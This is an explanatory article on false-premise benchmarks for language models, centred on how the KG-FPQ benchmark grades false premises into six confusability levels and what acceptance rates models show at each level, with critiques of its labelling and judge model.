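# Confusability levels in false-premise benchmarks: how the plausibility of a false premise affects whether language models accept it

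## What is a false premise, and what makes one easy to mistake for the truth?

A false premise is an untrue claim that a question or request takes for granted. People often include false premises in their questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they ask about things they only partly understand. A model may correct the mistake, or it may answer as if the premise were true, which gives the user another reason to believe it. Researchers measure how often models accept false premises using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A few of these benchmarks also grade each false premise by how easily someone could mistake it for a true one.

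John Lennon died in New York City. Suppose a false premise instead says that he died in Liverpool, in Tokyo, or in the *Mona Lisa*. A model that has the right fact could reject all three by the same check, but they don't look equally wrong. Liverpool is a city and Lennon's home town, Tokyo is a city with a thinner connection to his life, and the *Mona Lisa* is a painting, so it can't be a place of death. Most people would guess that Liverpool is the hardest for a model to reject. Testing that guess takes some care, because a claim can look true for several reasons, and a premise can be hard to reject for reasons unrelated to how true it looks.

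### Presupposition and accommodation

A false-premise question, such as "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?", is based on a false assumption. Its true-premise counterpart is the same question with the fact corrected, as in "Where in New York City did John Lennon die?"

The Liverpool question takes for granted that Lennon died in Liverpool but never states it. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and many ordinary words introduce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) includes the verb "stop" among its examples. Saying that China has stopped stockpiling metals presupposes that China used to stockpile them. A presupposition can remain when a statement becomes a question. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" implies both that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal. "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still implies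 the theft, but not the knave's guilt. A speaker can therefore introduce a claim without putting it up for discussion.

Listeners usually go along with a presupposition that is new to them, which is called accommodation. In *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, von Fintel (2006) gives the example of someone who arrives late and explains, "I had to take my daughter to the doctor." The others may never have heard of a daughter, but they add her to what they know without objecting. Von Fintel says accommodation can work when listeners have no view of their own and trust the speaker to know, or when they don't care enough about the point to interrupt.

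The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accommodation works only when the new information is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of a listener who doesn't know what animals the speaker owns. The listener will more readily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than the same sentence about a penguin. So plausibility, meaning how likely a claim seems to someone who has not checked it, already helps explain what human listeners accept, and experiments on people support this. The comparison with models is imperfect because von Fintel's listeners had no information about the daughter, whereas a model may well have the fact about Lennon and still accept Liverpool.

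### Question formats and scores

Researchers put false claims to models in two main formats. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *KG-FPQ*, a benchmark with six named levels of false premise, use both. In the yes/no format the question is "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" and the model must reply with one word. In the open format it is "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" and the model may write up to three sentences. (Papers call these the discriminative and the generative task.)

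The yes/no question asks whether Lennon died in Liverpool rather than presupposing it, so the model only has to check that claim. The open question presupposes the claim and asks for a place within the city, so the model has to notice the claim and object to it without being asked.

The acceptance rate is the share of false-premise questions that the model answers as if the premise were true. A rejection is a response that states or clearly implies that the premise is false. In the open format, researchers often use a second language model, called a judge model, to label each response as an acceptance or a rejection. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such judge, which gives a 1 if the response explicitly or implicitly challenges or corrects the false presupposition, and a 0 if it treats the presupposition as true. Under that rule, "Lennon died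 in New York City in 1980" should count as a rejection, even though it doesn't mention Liverpool.

Most papers report accuracy instead of acceptance. In the yes/no format, the right answer to a false-premise question is "no", so if every reply is a yes or a no, the acceptance rate is 100% minus the accuracy, and 70% accuracy means 30% acceptance. In the open format, this subtraction works only if every response clearly accepts or rejects the premise, and many don't. Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 German prompts that falsely placed a politician at another party's conference, ran each prompt three times on three models, and had people sort the responses under three labels. The last column below shows the acceptance rate a reader would infer by subtracting the rejection rate from 100%.

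| Model | Accepted | Imprecise | Rejected | 100% minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.96% | 5.96% | 84.08% | 15.92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.03% | 34.42% | 15.55% | 84.45% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.51% | 6.05% | 2.44% | 97.56% |

The shortcut causes little error for Mistral but a large one for Llama, because a third of Llama's responses neither accepted nor rejected the premise.

High accuracy can also come from response bias, a model's tendency to give the same answer whatever the question. A model that always says "no" scores 100% on yes/no questions with false premises without knowing anything about the subject. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama2-13B-Chat, which scored far below chance (50%) on yes/no questions with true premises but much better on those with false ones. The two Baichuan2 models mostly showed the opposite pattern. Including true-premise counterparts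 exposes this bias, and a benchmark without them can reward a model just for saying "no".

### Four sources of plausibility

Confusability is how easily a false premise could be mistaken for a true one. Measuring it requires a working definition, and the choice of definition matters because false claims can be plausible for at least four different reasons.

One thing that makes a false premise easy to mistake for the truth is closeness in meaning to the true fact. The claim that John Lennon died in Liverpool is closer to the truth in this sense than the claim that he died in the *Mona Lisa*. Zhu and colleagues measure closeness with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (John Lennon, place of death, New York City). They replace the object to make a false premise, then record how near the substitute is to Lennon in the graph and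 what it has in common with New York.

A claim can also be plausible because it describes an ordinary situation. Taking a dog to the vet sounds more likely than taking a penguin, whatever pets the speaker has, because people take dogs to the vet. Sieker and colleagues used the same principle to write their political prompts in pairs. In one version, the politician does something normal for a party conference, such as giving a speech, and in the other, something odd, such as singing karaoke. Neither event took place. The likely version also gains some plausibility from being close in meaning to the truth, since party leaders do give speeches at their own conferences.

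A false premise can also be easy to mistake for the truth because many people believe it. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2023) includes a question from an internet user who wonders how anything can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, since the two should balance out. The user assumes that both forces act on the same object, but they act on different objects, so they don't cancel. A Wikipedia passage printed beside the question suggests that loose paraphrases of Newton's law may have confused generations of students. The human writing used to train a model probably contains this error many times, stated with confidence, and is much less likely to contain the claim that Lennon died in Liverpool, which hardly anyone believes.

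A false premise can also involve a well-formed name for something that doesn't exist. Programmers build software from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code downloaded by name from a public registry. An invented name that follows the usual pattern looks just like a real one, and the only way to tell them apart is to check the registry. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on impossible programming requests, some of them for packages that don't exist. Even a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) invented code for every nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package in the test. The false premise here is that the package exists. Unlike a premise that says Liverpool when the truth is New York, it isn't an altered version of a true fact.

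A false premise can have one of these sources of plausibility without another. "Lennon died in Liverpool" is close to the truth, but few people believe it. The misreading of Newton's law is a common belief, wherever it might fall in a database. A benchmark that grades premises by closeness alone can only measure the effect of closeness. Separate evidence would be needed to show that popular misconceptions or invented package names have the same effect.

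### Other reasons a premise can be hard to reject

It is easy to confuse how plausible a claim is with how firmly the user asserts it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) kept the claims the same and changed only the request around them. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza stands east of the Nile (it stands to the west). At the mildest of five strengths, the user asks the model to verify the claim. At the next four, in order, the user says they have heard it, calls it widely accepted, asks for help with an article confirming it, and demands a comprehensive report. Across the false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro with step-by-step reasoning on responded accurately 84.0% of the time at the mildest strength and 58.8% at the strongest. GPT-OSS 20B with reasoning off fell from 72.7% to 15.5%.

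Confusability cannot explain those drops, because the Sphinx's location is just as easy to get wrong at every level of firmness. Firmness may not explain all of them either, because the two strongest versions also ask the model to write a document instead of answering a question, and a model may treat "write an article confirming X" as a writing assignment. Sathyanathan and colleagues also count a neutral response to a false claim as inaccurate, so their figures do not convert directly into acceptance rates.

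False premises also differ in how many steps it takes to check them, which is separate from how believable they are. Consider "How old was John Lennon when he died in the city of his birth?" The false claim is again that he died in Liverpool, but rejecting it now takes two facts, where he was born and where he died. *MultiHoax* (2025) is a collection of such multi-hop questions, in which a "hop" is a step of reasoning. (In work on knowledge graphs, a hop is a link between two entries and measures how close they are.) *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that take images as well as text, and sorts false premises into three main types and thirteen subtypes by the ability a model needs to spot them. This also classifies premises by the work involved in checking them and doesn't measure how believable each one is.

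When a topic is obscure, a model may not know the fact that a false premise contradicts. For example, a model that doesn't know where a minor composer died can't tell the right city from a wrong one, but it can still reject a painting as his place of death because a painting isn't a place. Ignorance alone would therefore lead the model to accept plausible premises often and absurd ones rarely, which is the same pattern we would expect if plausibility misled a model that knew the fact. To guard against this, Zhu and colleagues first ask the true-premise question in yes/no form and drop the fact if the model answers "no". This filter helps, but a model biased towards "yes" will pass it without knowing the fact.

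The same researchers compared models' knowledge of art, people and places with their ability to reject false premises about them. Models did best on true-premise questions about people, but they were best at rejecting false premises about places. So models don't necessarily resist false premises best on the subjects they know best, although three subjects are weak evidence for a general rule.

Finally, a false claim can be impossible or merely untrue. Lennon could have died in Tokyo but didn't, whereas he could not have died in the *Mona Lisa*. Impossible claims are often the least confusable, but some sound reasonable. For example, a user might ask for a program that can tell, for any other program, whether it will ever finish running, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist. The distinction matters in practice because *Refusing the Impossible* found that larger models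 were better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, while their tendency to invent code for plausible nonexistent packages barely changed with size.

### Why one overall score is not enough

Most early collections of false-premise questions, including CREPE, lacked any such grading. Yu and colleagues wanted CREPE to contain questions that real people had asked in earnest, so they took them from a Reddit forum where users request simple explanations. Annotators used the most upvoted comment under each question to decide whether it contained a false presupposition. Of the 8,466 labelled questions, 2,202 (26%) did.

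The task was hard. The best system that had to find its own evidence had a macro-F1 of 67.1%, a measure that gives equal weight to questions with and without a false presupposition. People who could search the web but could not see the comment scored only 70.9%, partly because they disagreed about which assumptions the questions contained.

An overall score doesn't show which kinds of error a model missed. On a benchmark of 100 false-premise questions, half with obvious errors and half with subtle ones, a model that catches all 50 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones scores 60, the same as a model that catches 30 of each. The first model has trouble with plausible falsehoods in particular, while the second has trouble with false premises in general, so they would need different remedies.

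Yu and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 questions by type. For instance, 30% had a false predicate (a user asks how power plants store current, which they don't) and 22% had a false relationship between facts, often a causal one. They also report that models had more difficulty with implicit presuppositions than with explicit ones. Both observations concern the form of the error rather than its plausibility, since any of these presuppositions could be believable or silly.

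Rating each Reddit question for plausibility would not be enough, because the questions also differ in topic, wording and obscurity, and any of these could explain a difference between the believable ones and the absurd ones. Of the five earlier datasets that Zhu and colleagues compare with their own, only FalseQA varied confusability at all. A cleaner test starts from a single fact, such as where Lennon died, and changes only the place named in the question.

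## How does the KG-FPQ benchmark build its six levels of confusability?

Zhu and colleagues presented KG-FPQ, which is built from 14,860 facts, at the COLING conference on computational linguistics in January 2025. They made six false versions of each fact by replacing a single item, then turned each version into questions. Each false version is assigned to one of six levels based on the new item's position in a knowledge graph. The paper doesn't mention asking people to rate how believable the false versions were, so the levels are predictions about confusability that must be tested on models.

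### From a database entry to a question

KG-FPQ takes its facts from KoPL, a subset of Wikidata, a free, volunteer-maintained database. Every entity in KoPL (a person, place, work or anything else with its own entry) has exactly one concept, a label for the kind of thing it is. LeBron James, for example, has the concept "basketball player". KoPL has 794 concepts and 363 relations.

Zhu and colleagues sorted the concepts into subject areas by common knowledge and used three of them: Art, People and Place. They picked the relations for each area by hand. Each relation had to suit its area and have one clear meaning. For example, "continent" suited places but not films, and "sex or gender" was clear enough, while "family" was too ambiguous. KoPL holds more usable triples than the benchmark needed, so they sampled about 5,000 per area.

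| Area | Subjects | Relations | True triples | Example subjects | Example relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 1,754 | 33 | 4,969 | *Titanic*, *Hamlet* | cast member, composer |
| People | 912 | 57 | 4,897 | Albert Einstein, Superman | occupation, place of birth |
| Place | 713 | 28 | 4,994 | Tokyo, English Channel | shares border with, capital of |

The questions come in clusters because the same subject appears in several triples. A subject in the Place area has seven true triples on average, which lead to 84 false-premise questions. A model that knows little about one small country could get many of the 84 wrong for the same reason, so the benchmark provides less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

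GPT-3.5 wrote the yes/no questions and GPT-4 wrote the open ones, each working from the true triple and three worked examples. For the triple (Steven Spielberg, spouse, Amy Irving), the yes/no question is "Is Steven Spielberg married to Amy Irving?" and the open one is "When did Steven Spielberg and Amy Irving get married?" The prompt required GPT-4 to include both names exactly as they appeared in the triple, because a program then searched the question for the original object and replaced it with a false one. The six false-premise questions made from a triple in each format therefore differ only in the substituted name.

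With this procedure, an open-format question already contains the object, so its answer has to be something else, such as a wedding date. That detail is not in the triple, and a model can have learned that Spielberg married Irving without having learned when.

A trial run on 1,000 triples exposed three problems. In (Daredevil, present in, Daredevil), a character and a work have the same name, so the program replaced both and produced "Is Czechoslovakia present in the work Czechoslovakia?" Some relations led to broken English, as in "Is John Lennon languages spoken English?" The open questions also misused question words. Zhu and colleagues dropped triples in which the object's name was the same as the subject's or part of it, and removed the relations that led to broken English. Co-authors who were master's students in natural language processing then reviewed all the open questions by hand,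 correcting grammar and meaning.

Find-and-replace can still produce awkward wording. One question printed in the paper reads "What was the reason behind Walt Disney's citizenship in the Nepal?" The original presumably said "the United States of America", and the program didn't remove "the". This error could help a model detect a problem even without any information about Disney. Such errors are probably more common when the substitute is a different kind of thing from the original, since the sentence was written to fit the original. If so, awkward wording makes the more absurd premises slightly easier to reject.

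The benchmark's three areas contain 14,860 true triples (4,969 + 4,897 + 4,994). Six edits of each triple give 89,160 false premises, and two question formats for each premise give 178,320 questions, which the paper rounds to 178,000. Each true triple also has a true-premise question in both formats, which adds another 29,720. Most of the process is automatic, so other researchers could rerun it to produce new questions.

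### Distance and association

Zhu and colleagues choose the substitute by two properties, distance and association. Distance is whether the substitute is a neighbour or non-neighbour of the subject in the graph. Association is what the substitute has in common with the original object, and they measure it by concept or by relation.

Liverpool and New York City pass the concept test because both are cities, whereas a painting has a different concept. The paper defines the relation test only as whether the two objects "share the same relation". A non-neighbour has no direct link to Lennon, so the shared relation can't be a link to him. It most naturally means that the substitute has the same role in someone else's triple. For example, an island where another person died would pass the test for "place of death".

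Two distances and four kinds of association (same or different concept, same or different relation) would make eight levels. KG-FPQ has six because it uses the relation test only for non-neighbours. Zhu and colleagues don't explain this choice, but it may be because a substitute with the same direct relation to the subject would make a true statement. If somebody is a citizen of two countries, swapping one for the other doesn't create a false premise. Zhu and colleagues do point out that Liverpool's relation to Lennon differs from New York's.

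Each class name combines the two properties. The table gives one example for each of the six classes, based on the triple (John Lennon, place of death, New York City).

| Class | Full name | Substitute | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSC | Neighbor-Same-Concept | Liverpool | One link from Lennon, and a city |
| NDC | Neighbor-Different-Concept | The Beatles | One link from Lennon, but a band |
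| NNSC | Not-Neighbor-Same-Concept | Winnipeg | No close link to Lennon, but a city |
| NNDC | Not-Neighbor-Different-Concept | *Mona Lisa* | No close link to Lennon, and a painting |
| NNSR | Not-Neighbor-Same-Relation | Saint Helena | No close link to Lennon, but Napoleon's place of death |
| NNDR | Not-Neighbor-Different-Relation | *Hamlet* | No close link to Lennon, and nobody's place of death |

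Liverpool and the *Mona Lisa* are Zhu and colleagues' examples. The other four are illustrations that assume KoPL contains the links described and has no short path from Lennon to Winnipeg, Saint Helena or *Hamlet*. The *Hamlet* substitute produces the questions "Did John Lennon die in *Hamlet*?" and "Where in *Hamlet* did John Lennon die?"

Some substitutes would fit more than one class. If KoPL includes anyone who died in Winnipeg, the city would qualify for NNSR as well as NNSC. The *Mona Lisa*, the NNDC example, is nobody's place of death, so it would also qualify for NNDR. The six classes are better understood as methods for choosing a substitute than as separate kinds of false claim. The amount of overlap depends on the relation. Most recorded places of death are towns and cities, so for that relation the same-concept and same-relation methods give similar lists of candidates. The lists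 differ more for "shares border with", because a country can border a sea, which has a different concept.

"Different concept" also covers a wide range of errors. KoPL has separate concepts for films and television series, and for directors and scientists, so replacing a director with a scientist counts as a change of concept, as does replacing a city with a painting. Rejecting the first replacement requires some knowledge of the people involved, but the second makes the question nonsensical. NDC and NNDC can contain both kinds of premise.

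### How far away a neighbour can be

In KG-FPQ, a neighbour can be up to five hops (links in the graph) from the subject. Liverpool is one hop from Lennon. Tokyo would be two hops away if KoPL records that Lennon married Yoko Ono and that she comes from Tokyo. Tokyo would then be an NSC substitute, like Liverpool, despite its less direct connection to Lennon.

At five hops the connection can be very weak. Zhu and colleagues publish the number of neighbour substitutes at each distance, and the averages in the last column of the table below are calculated from those counts.

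| Area and class | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | Average hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art, NSC | 1,988 | 342 | 500 | 748 | 1,391 | 2.8 |
| Art, NDC | 764 | 168 | 389 | 1,038 | 2,610 | 3.9 |
| People, NSC | 858 | 370 | 937 | 807 | 1,925 | 3.5 |
| People, NDC | 923 | 234 | 575 | 943 | 2,222 | 3.7 |
| Place, NSC | 237 | 244 | 610 | 1,133 | 2,770 | 4.2 |
| Place, NDC | 403 | 150 | 509 | 1,043 | 2,889 | 4.2 |

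The NSC substitute in the Liverpool example is closer to the subject than usual. Across the three areas, only 3,083 of the 14,860 NSC substitutes (21%) are one hop from the subject, while 41% are five hops away, the maximum distance for a neighbour.

The mixture also varies by area. In Art, 1,988 of the 4,969 NSC substitutes (40%) are one hop away, compared with 237 of 4,994 (5%) in Place. The average NSC score for Art therefore includes many more premises like the Liverpool one than the average for Place does. If models did better on NSC questions about places than on those about art, the longer distances in Place could explain some of the difference, even if models handled both subjects equally well.

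Distance can also interfere with comparisons within one area. NSC and NDC are supposed to differ only in whether the substitute has the same concept as the original object. In Art, however, the average NSC substitute is 2.8 hops from the subject and the average NDC substitute is 3.9, so a gap between the two scores could come from concept, distance or both. The comparison is fairer in Place, where both averages are 4.2. Zhu and colleagues also report accuracy for each number of hops, which helps separate the two effects.

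The distance between two entities depends on the direction in which a path can follow links. Lennon was British, Britain has diplomatic relations with France, the Louvre is in France, and the Louvre holds the *Mona Lisa*. If a graph contained all of these facts and a path could follow links in either direction, the *Mona Lisa* would be four hops from Lennon and would count as a neighbour. If a path could only run from subject to object, it would stop at France, because the triple runs from the Louvre to France. The text doesn't specify which rule Zhu and colleagues used. They classify the *Mona Lisa* as a non-neighbour, which fits the one-way rule but also fits a graph that lacks one of those facts.

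### Why the six classes do not form a ladder

KG-FPQ's design supports only a partial order of its six confusability levels, in which some pairs of levels can be ranked and others can't, rather than the scale from one to six that the word "levels" suggests.

If a substitute becomes more confusable the closer it is to the subject and the more it has in common with the original object, NSC should be the most confusable of the four classes that use the concept test, because it is high on both properties. NNDC should be the least confusable, because it is low on both. NDC and NNSC should fall in between, since each is high on one property and low on the other, but the design doesn't establish which property matters more.

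Whether an NDC or an NNSC substitute is more confusable may depend on the relation, so examples don't settle the question either. For Lennon's place of death, Winnipeg (NNSC) seems much more believable than the Beatles (NDC). But in the triple (*Titanic*, cast member, Leonardo DiCaprio), DiCaprio could be replaced with James Cameron, who directed the film. If KoPL labels DiCaprio an actor and Cameron a director, Cameron is an NDC substitute, while an actor with no connection to the film would be an NNSC substitute. A model might well be more likely to accept Cameron, since his name appears so often beside the film's title.

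The two classes that use the relation test are harder to place. NNSR should be more confusable than NNDR, but the design gives no reason to rank either of them against the other four. Winnipeg shares a concept with New York and Saint Helena shares a relation with it, and these are different kinds of similarity. Six classes make 15 possible pairs, and the two assumptions about distance and association rank only six of those:

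- NSC above NDC, NNSC and NNDC
- NDC above NNDC
- NNSC above NNDC
- NNSR above NNDR

The design predicts no order for the remaining nine pairs. Zhu and colleagues mostly compare pairs that the design does rank. They compare NSC with NNSC to study distance, and NSC with NDC, NNSC with NNDC, and NNSR with NNDR to study association. They also compare NNSC with NNSR, which the design does not rank, to find out whether a shared concept or a shared relation misleads models more. The answer varied with the subject area.

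For the same reason, a line chart of scores for classes one to six would be misleading. Its slope would depend on the order chosen for the nine unranked pairs. The design also doesn't define the distance between the classes it does rank, so the step from NSC to NNSC may not equal the step from NNSC to NNDC.

### When a "false" premise is true

An edited triple may be true. Triples in the benchmark are labeled false because they were edited, but no database contains every fact, so a true statement missing from KoPL can enter the benchmark with the label "false". A model that correctly accepts that premise would then be marked wrong.

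Alfred Hitchcock directed *Psycho* and appears in it briefly, but a graph might list him as the director and not as a cast member. He would then be one hop from the film, and an edit could replace Anthony Perkins with Hitchcock as a cast member. If the graph gave both men the same concept, this would be an NSC edit. The benchmark would count "yes" as the wrong answer to "Was Alfred Hitchcock a cast member of *Psycho*?", even though he appears in the film.

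Relations that allow several true answers carry the most risk. A film has many cast members, a person can have several occupations, and a country can share borders with many others. Zhu and colleagues list all three as representative relations, along with others, such as "place of birth", that normally have one answer.

Even when a relation has only one answer, a substitution can leave the premise true if one place lies inside another. John Lennon died in New York City, so he also died in the United States. The United States is two hops from Lennon, through New York City, and a country has a different concept from a city, so it could serve as an NDC substitute under the rules above. "Where in the United States did John Lennon die?" would then count as a false-premise question, although its premise is true. The steps that Zhu and colleagues describe would not rule this edit out, so different-concept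 substitutes carry this risk too.

Close substitutes are probably true by accident more often than distant ones, because facts missing from the knowledge graph about a film usually involve people already connected with it, and those missing about a person usually involve places where they lived or worked. The risk is probably greatest for NSC in Art, where 40% of the substitutes are one hop away and relations such as "cast member" have many correct answers.

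This would bias the benchmark toward its own hypothesis. Suppose that 5% of NSC edits were true and no NNSC edits were. A model that always answered correctly would score 95% on NSC and 100% on NNSC. The five-point gap would look like an effect of confusability, but it would come entirely from wrong labels. Labelling errors are less likely to explain a much larger gap, since they would have to affect a similarly large share of the edits.

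The safeguards in the paper cover only part of this problem. The hand review covered grammar and meaning, and Zhu and colleagues don't describe anyone checking the edited facts against an outside source. They describe the reviewers as correcting GPT-4's text, and GPT-4 wrote only the true-premise versions of the open questions, so the reviewers may have worked mainly on questions that didn't yet contain a false object. Asking a model the true-premise question first doesn't help either, because it tests only the original fact.

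Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that knowledge graphs are hard to keep up to date and this may lead to some misjudgments. That covers facts that changed after someone entered them, but Hitchcock's appearance in *Psycho* was true from the start. They don't estimate how many edits are true for either reason. The dataset is public, so anyone could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of one-hop NSC edits against other sources. A matching sample of NNSC edits would show whether the errors are concentrated among the close substitutes.

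## How often do models accept a false premise at each of the six levels?

In the yes/no format, models accepted the most confusable premises in KG-FPQ (NSC, such as Liverpool) about 2.5 to 4.5 times as often as the least confusable ones (NNDC, such as the *Mona Lisa*), depending on the subject area. The trend is weaker in the open format and only partly holds for questions about art. Zhu and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date as a measure of current models. They are still useful for comparing the levels, because each model answered questions at all six levels about the same facts.

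### How the evaluation worked

Zhu and colleagues tested a model on the six false versions of a fact only if it had first said "yes" to the true version. They asked each question three times, with settings that allow some randomness in the responses, and used the majority result.

Eight open-weight models answered in both formats: ChatGLM3-6B, Llama3-8B, and two sizes each of Baichuan2, Qwen1.5 and Llama2. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered only the yes/no questions.

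A word match is enough to score yes/no replies. For the open format, Zhu and colleagues built a judge model called FPQ-Judge by fine-tuning Llama3-8B on about 28,000 labelled answers. GPT-3.5 wrote about 13,000 of these, some deliberately true and others deliberately false. The other 15,000 or so were real responses from the tested models that people had labelled. FPQ-Judge agreed with the correct label on 99.3% of a test set written by GPT-3.5, but on only 93% of 6,300 human-labelled responses. The 93% figure is more relevant because FPQ-Judge had to judge real responses.

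FPQ-Judge labels each answer as either factual or not factual. Even a vague response, of the kind that Sieker and colleagues often got from Llama-3-8B, must receive one of these labels. An open-format acceptance rate from KG-FPQ is therefore, strictly speaking, the share of responses that the judge labeled not factual.

Filtering by the true version also means that different models answered questions about different facts. Llama2-13B said "yes" to 19.1% of the true-premise questions in Art, which leaves about 950 of the 4,969 facts, while Baichuan2-13B said "yes" to 90.2%, which leaves about 4,480. A difference between those two models could partly reflect the different facts they were tested on. Comparing levels within one model avoids this problem because each fact that passes the filter is tested with all six of its false versions.

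### Acceptance rates by level

The table gives the average acceptance rate at each level, calculated as 100% minus the published accuracy. The yes/no columns are averages across ten models, and the open columns are averages across eight.

| Level and example | Art, yes/no | People, yes/no | Place, yes/no | Art, open | People, open | Place, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSC (Liverpool) | 30.2% | 37.0% | 24.9% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 45.5% |
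| NDC (The Beatles) | 17.1% | 24.9% | 13.8% | 51.8% | 43.6% | 38.2% |
| NNSC (Winnipeg) | 21.9% | 23.7% | 15.8% | 47.1% | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| NNDC (*Mona Lisa*) | 12.1% | 14.8% | 5.5% | 45.1% | 34.7% | 32.2% |
| NNSR (Saint Helena) | 26.2% | 19.0% | 10.5% | 51.0% | 39.7% | 34.5% |
| NNDR (*Hamlet*) | 13.3% | 14.9% | 5.8% | 45.0% | 34.4% | 32.1% |

Between NSC and NNDC, yes/no acceptance falls from 30.2% to 12.1% in Art, from 37.0% to 14.8% in People, and from 24.9% to 5.5% in Place. In every area, all ten models in the yes/no format and all eight in the open format accepted NSC premises more often than NNDC premises. These 54 comparisons are far from independent, however, because the models share many of the same facts and several come from the same family.

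The design also ranks five other pairs of levels. Across all six pairs, individual models followed the predicted order in 177 of 180 yes/no comparisons, and the three exceptions all involve NNSR and NNDR. In the open format, they followed it in 131 of 144 comparisons, and nine of the thirteen exceptions are in Art.

Both properties behind the levels seem to matter. Among neighbours, a same-concept substitute raised yes/no acceptance by 13 points in Art, 12 in People and 11 in Place. The unequal distances in Art can't fully explain the increase there, because it is almost as large in Place, where both kinds of substitute are equally far from the subject on average.

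Whether the substitute was a neighbour had an effect of similar size. Among same-concept substitutes, models accepted neighbours (NSC) more often than non-neighbours (NNSC), by 8 points in Art, 13 in People and 9 in Place.

GPT-4 was among the hardest of the ten models to fool, and its errors were concentrated among the more confusable premises. On questions about people, it accepted 21.7% of NSC premises and 1.2% of NNDC premises. Each level has the same number of questions, so NSC premises made up a sixth of the false premises about people, but more than half of those GPT-4 accepted. Baichuan2-13B accepted 52.7% of NSC premises and 33.6% of NNDC premises about people, and NSC premises made up only about a fifth of those it accepted. An overall score would reflect GPT-4's better performance but not this difference in how the two models' errors were distributed across levels.

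Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may be correct answers to mislabelled questions, as with Hitchcock and *Psycho*. In Art, GPT-4 accepted 12.6% of NSC premises and 2.3% of NNSC premises. If about one NSC edit in ten were true, wrong labels alone could account for that gap. Explaining the 16-point gap between the same levels in People would take many more wrong labels. Without an estimate of how many labels are wrong, the evidence for the distance effect is weakest for strong models, because their few real errors are easy to confuse with mistakes in the benchmark.

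### Acceptance by number of hops

Zhu and colleagues also split the results for neighbours by number of hops. For NSC premises in Art, most models grew more accurate as the number of hops increased, and the trend was clearer in the yes/no format. They report this trend in charts, without exact figures.

The hop results are weaker evidence than the comparison between levels. Each fact has only one NSC edit, so the one-hop and five-hop premises come from different facts, and perhaps from different relations. For example, a film's one-hop neighbours may include its director and its other actors, so one-hop edits may involve "cast member" unusually often. If models find questions about casts hard for some other reason, acceptance would be higher at one hop even if distance had no effect.

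Comparing the three areas gives a rough check on the effect of hops. One-hop NSC substitutes are far more common in Art than in Place, so if the number of hops were the main influence, being a neighbour should raise acceptance much more in Art. The increase was about the same in both (8 points in Art and 9 in Place), and it was largest in People, where the share of one-hop substitutes is between the other two. The number of hops may matter, but it doesn't explain the differences between areas.

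### Where the pattern weakens

Zhu and colleagues write that accuracy is consistently lower on NSC than on NDC in every area and format. This is true of their published averages, but in Art's open format the gap is only 0.2 points, with 52.0% of NSC premises and 51.8% of NDC premises accepted. The gap almost disappears when the averages are recalculated from the eight models' own scores, and four of the eight accepted NDC premises more often than NSC premises.

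Llama3-8B reversed the predicted order by the widest margin, accepting 35.6% of NSC premises and 44.4% of NDC premises. It also reversed NNSC and NNDC, by 6 points. In the yes/no format, however, it followed the predicted order in Art, accepting 23.0% of NSC premises and 10.0% of NDC premises. Substituting a different kind of thing made the error easier to catch when the model was asked about it directly, but helped less when the premise was part of a question about something else. One possible reason is that the model may read a question with an NDC premise charitably. If a question assumed that James Cameron was in the cast of *Titanic*, a model might take it as a clumsy question about his work on the film and answer that instead. Nobody has tested this explanation on KG-FPQ.

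The design implies no order between NDC and NNSC, and the results show no consistent one. In the yes/no format, models accepted NNSC premises more often than NDC premises in Art (21.9% and 17.1%) and Place (15.8% and 13.8%), but slightly less often in People (23.7% and 24.9%). In Art, the order also reverses between formats. Neither closeness to the subject nor being the right kind of thing consistently has more influence on whether models accept a premise.

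The paper's comparison of NNSC with NNSR contains a mistake. According to the text, a shared concept (NNSC) misled models more in Art, and a shared relation (NNSR) misled them more in People and Place. The scores show the opposite in all three areas and both formats. In Art, for instance, models accepted 26.2% of NNSR premises and 21.9% of NNSC premises in the yes/no format. The mistake seems to come from reading higher accuracy as stronger interference. Which of the two misleads models more still depends on the area, but with the areas swapped.

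Errors by FPQ-Judge add uncertainty to all the open-format results. If the judge gets 7% of responses wrong, and is equally likely to err on acceptances and rejections at every level, its errors slightly shrink the gaps between levels and can't create any. But its errors might be uneven. For example, it might miss subtle rejections more often when the substitute is close to the truth. Gaps of around 7 points or less would then be hard to trust, including the 6.9-point open-format drop from NSC to NNDC in Art. Uneven errors could explain the corresponding drops of 13.3 points in Place and 17.7 in People only if they ran strongly in opposite directions at the two levels. Zhu and colleagues report the judge's accuracy as a single figure, so readers can't check whether its errors vary by level or by model.

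### Response bias in two models

Every true-premise question in KG-FPQ has the answer "yes", so a model's general tendency to say "yes" or "no" affects both how knowledgeable and how easily fooled it appears. A model that said "yes" nine times out of ten, whatever the question, would answer about 90% of the true-premise questions correctly but also accept about 90% of the false premises. If it said "yes" only one time in ten, both figures would fall to about 10%.

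The results for Art come uncomfortably close to this. The table lists the ten models by how often they said "yes" to true premises.

| Model | "Yes" to true premises | NSC accepted | NNDC accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
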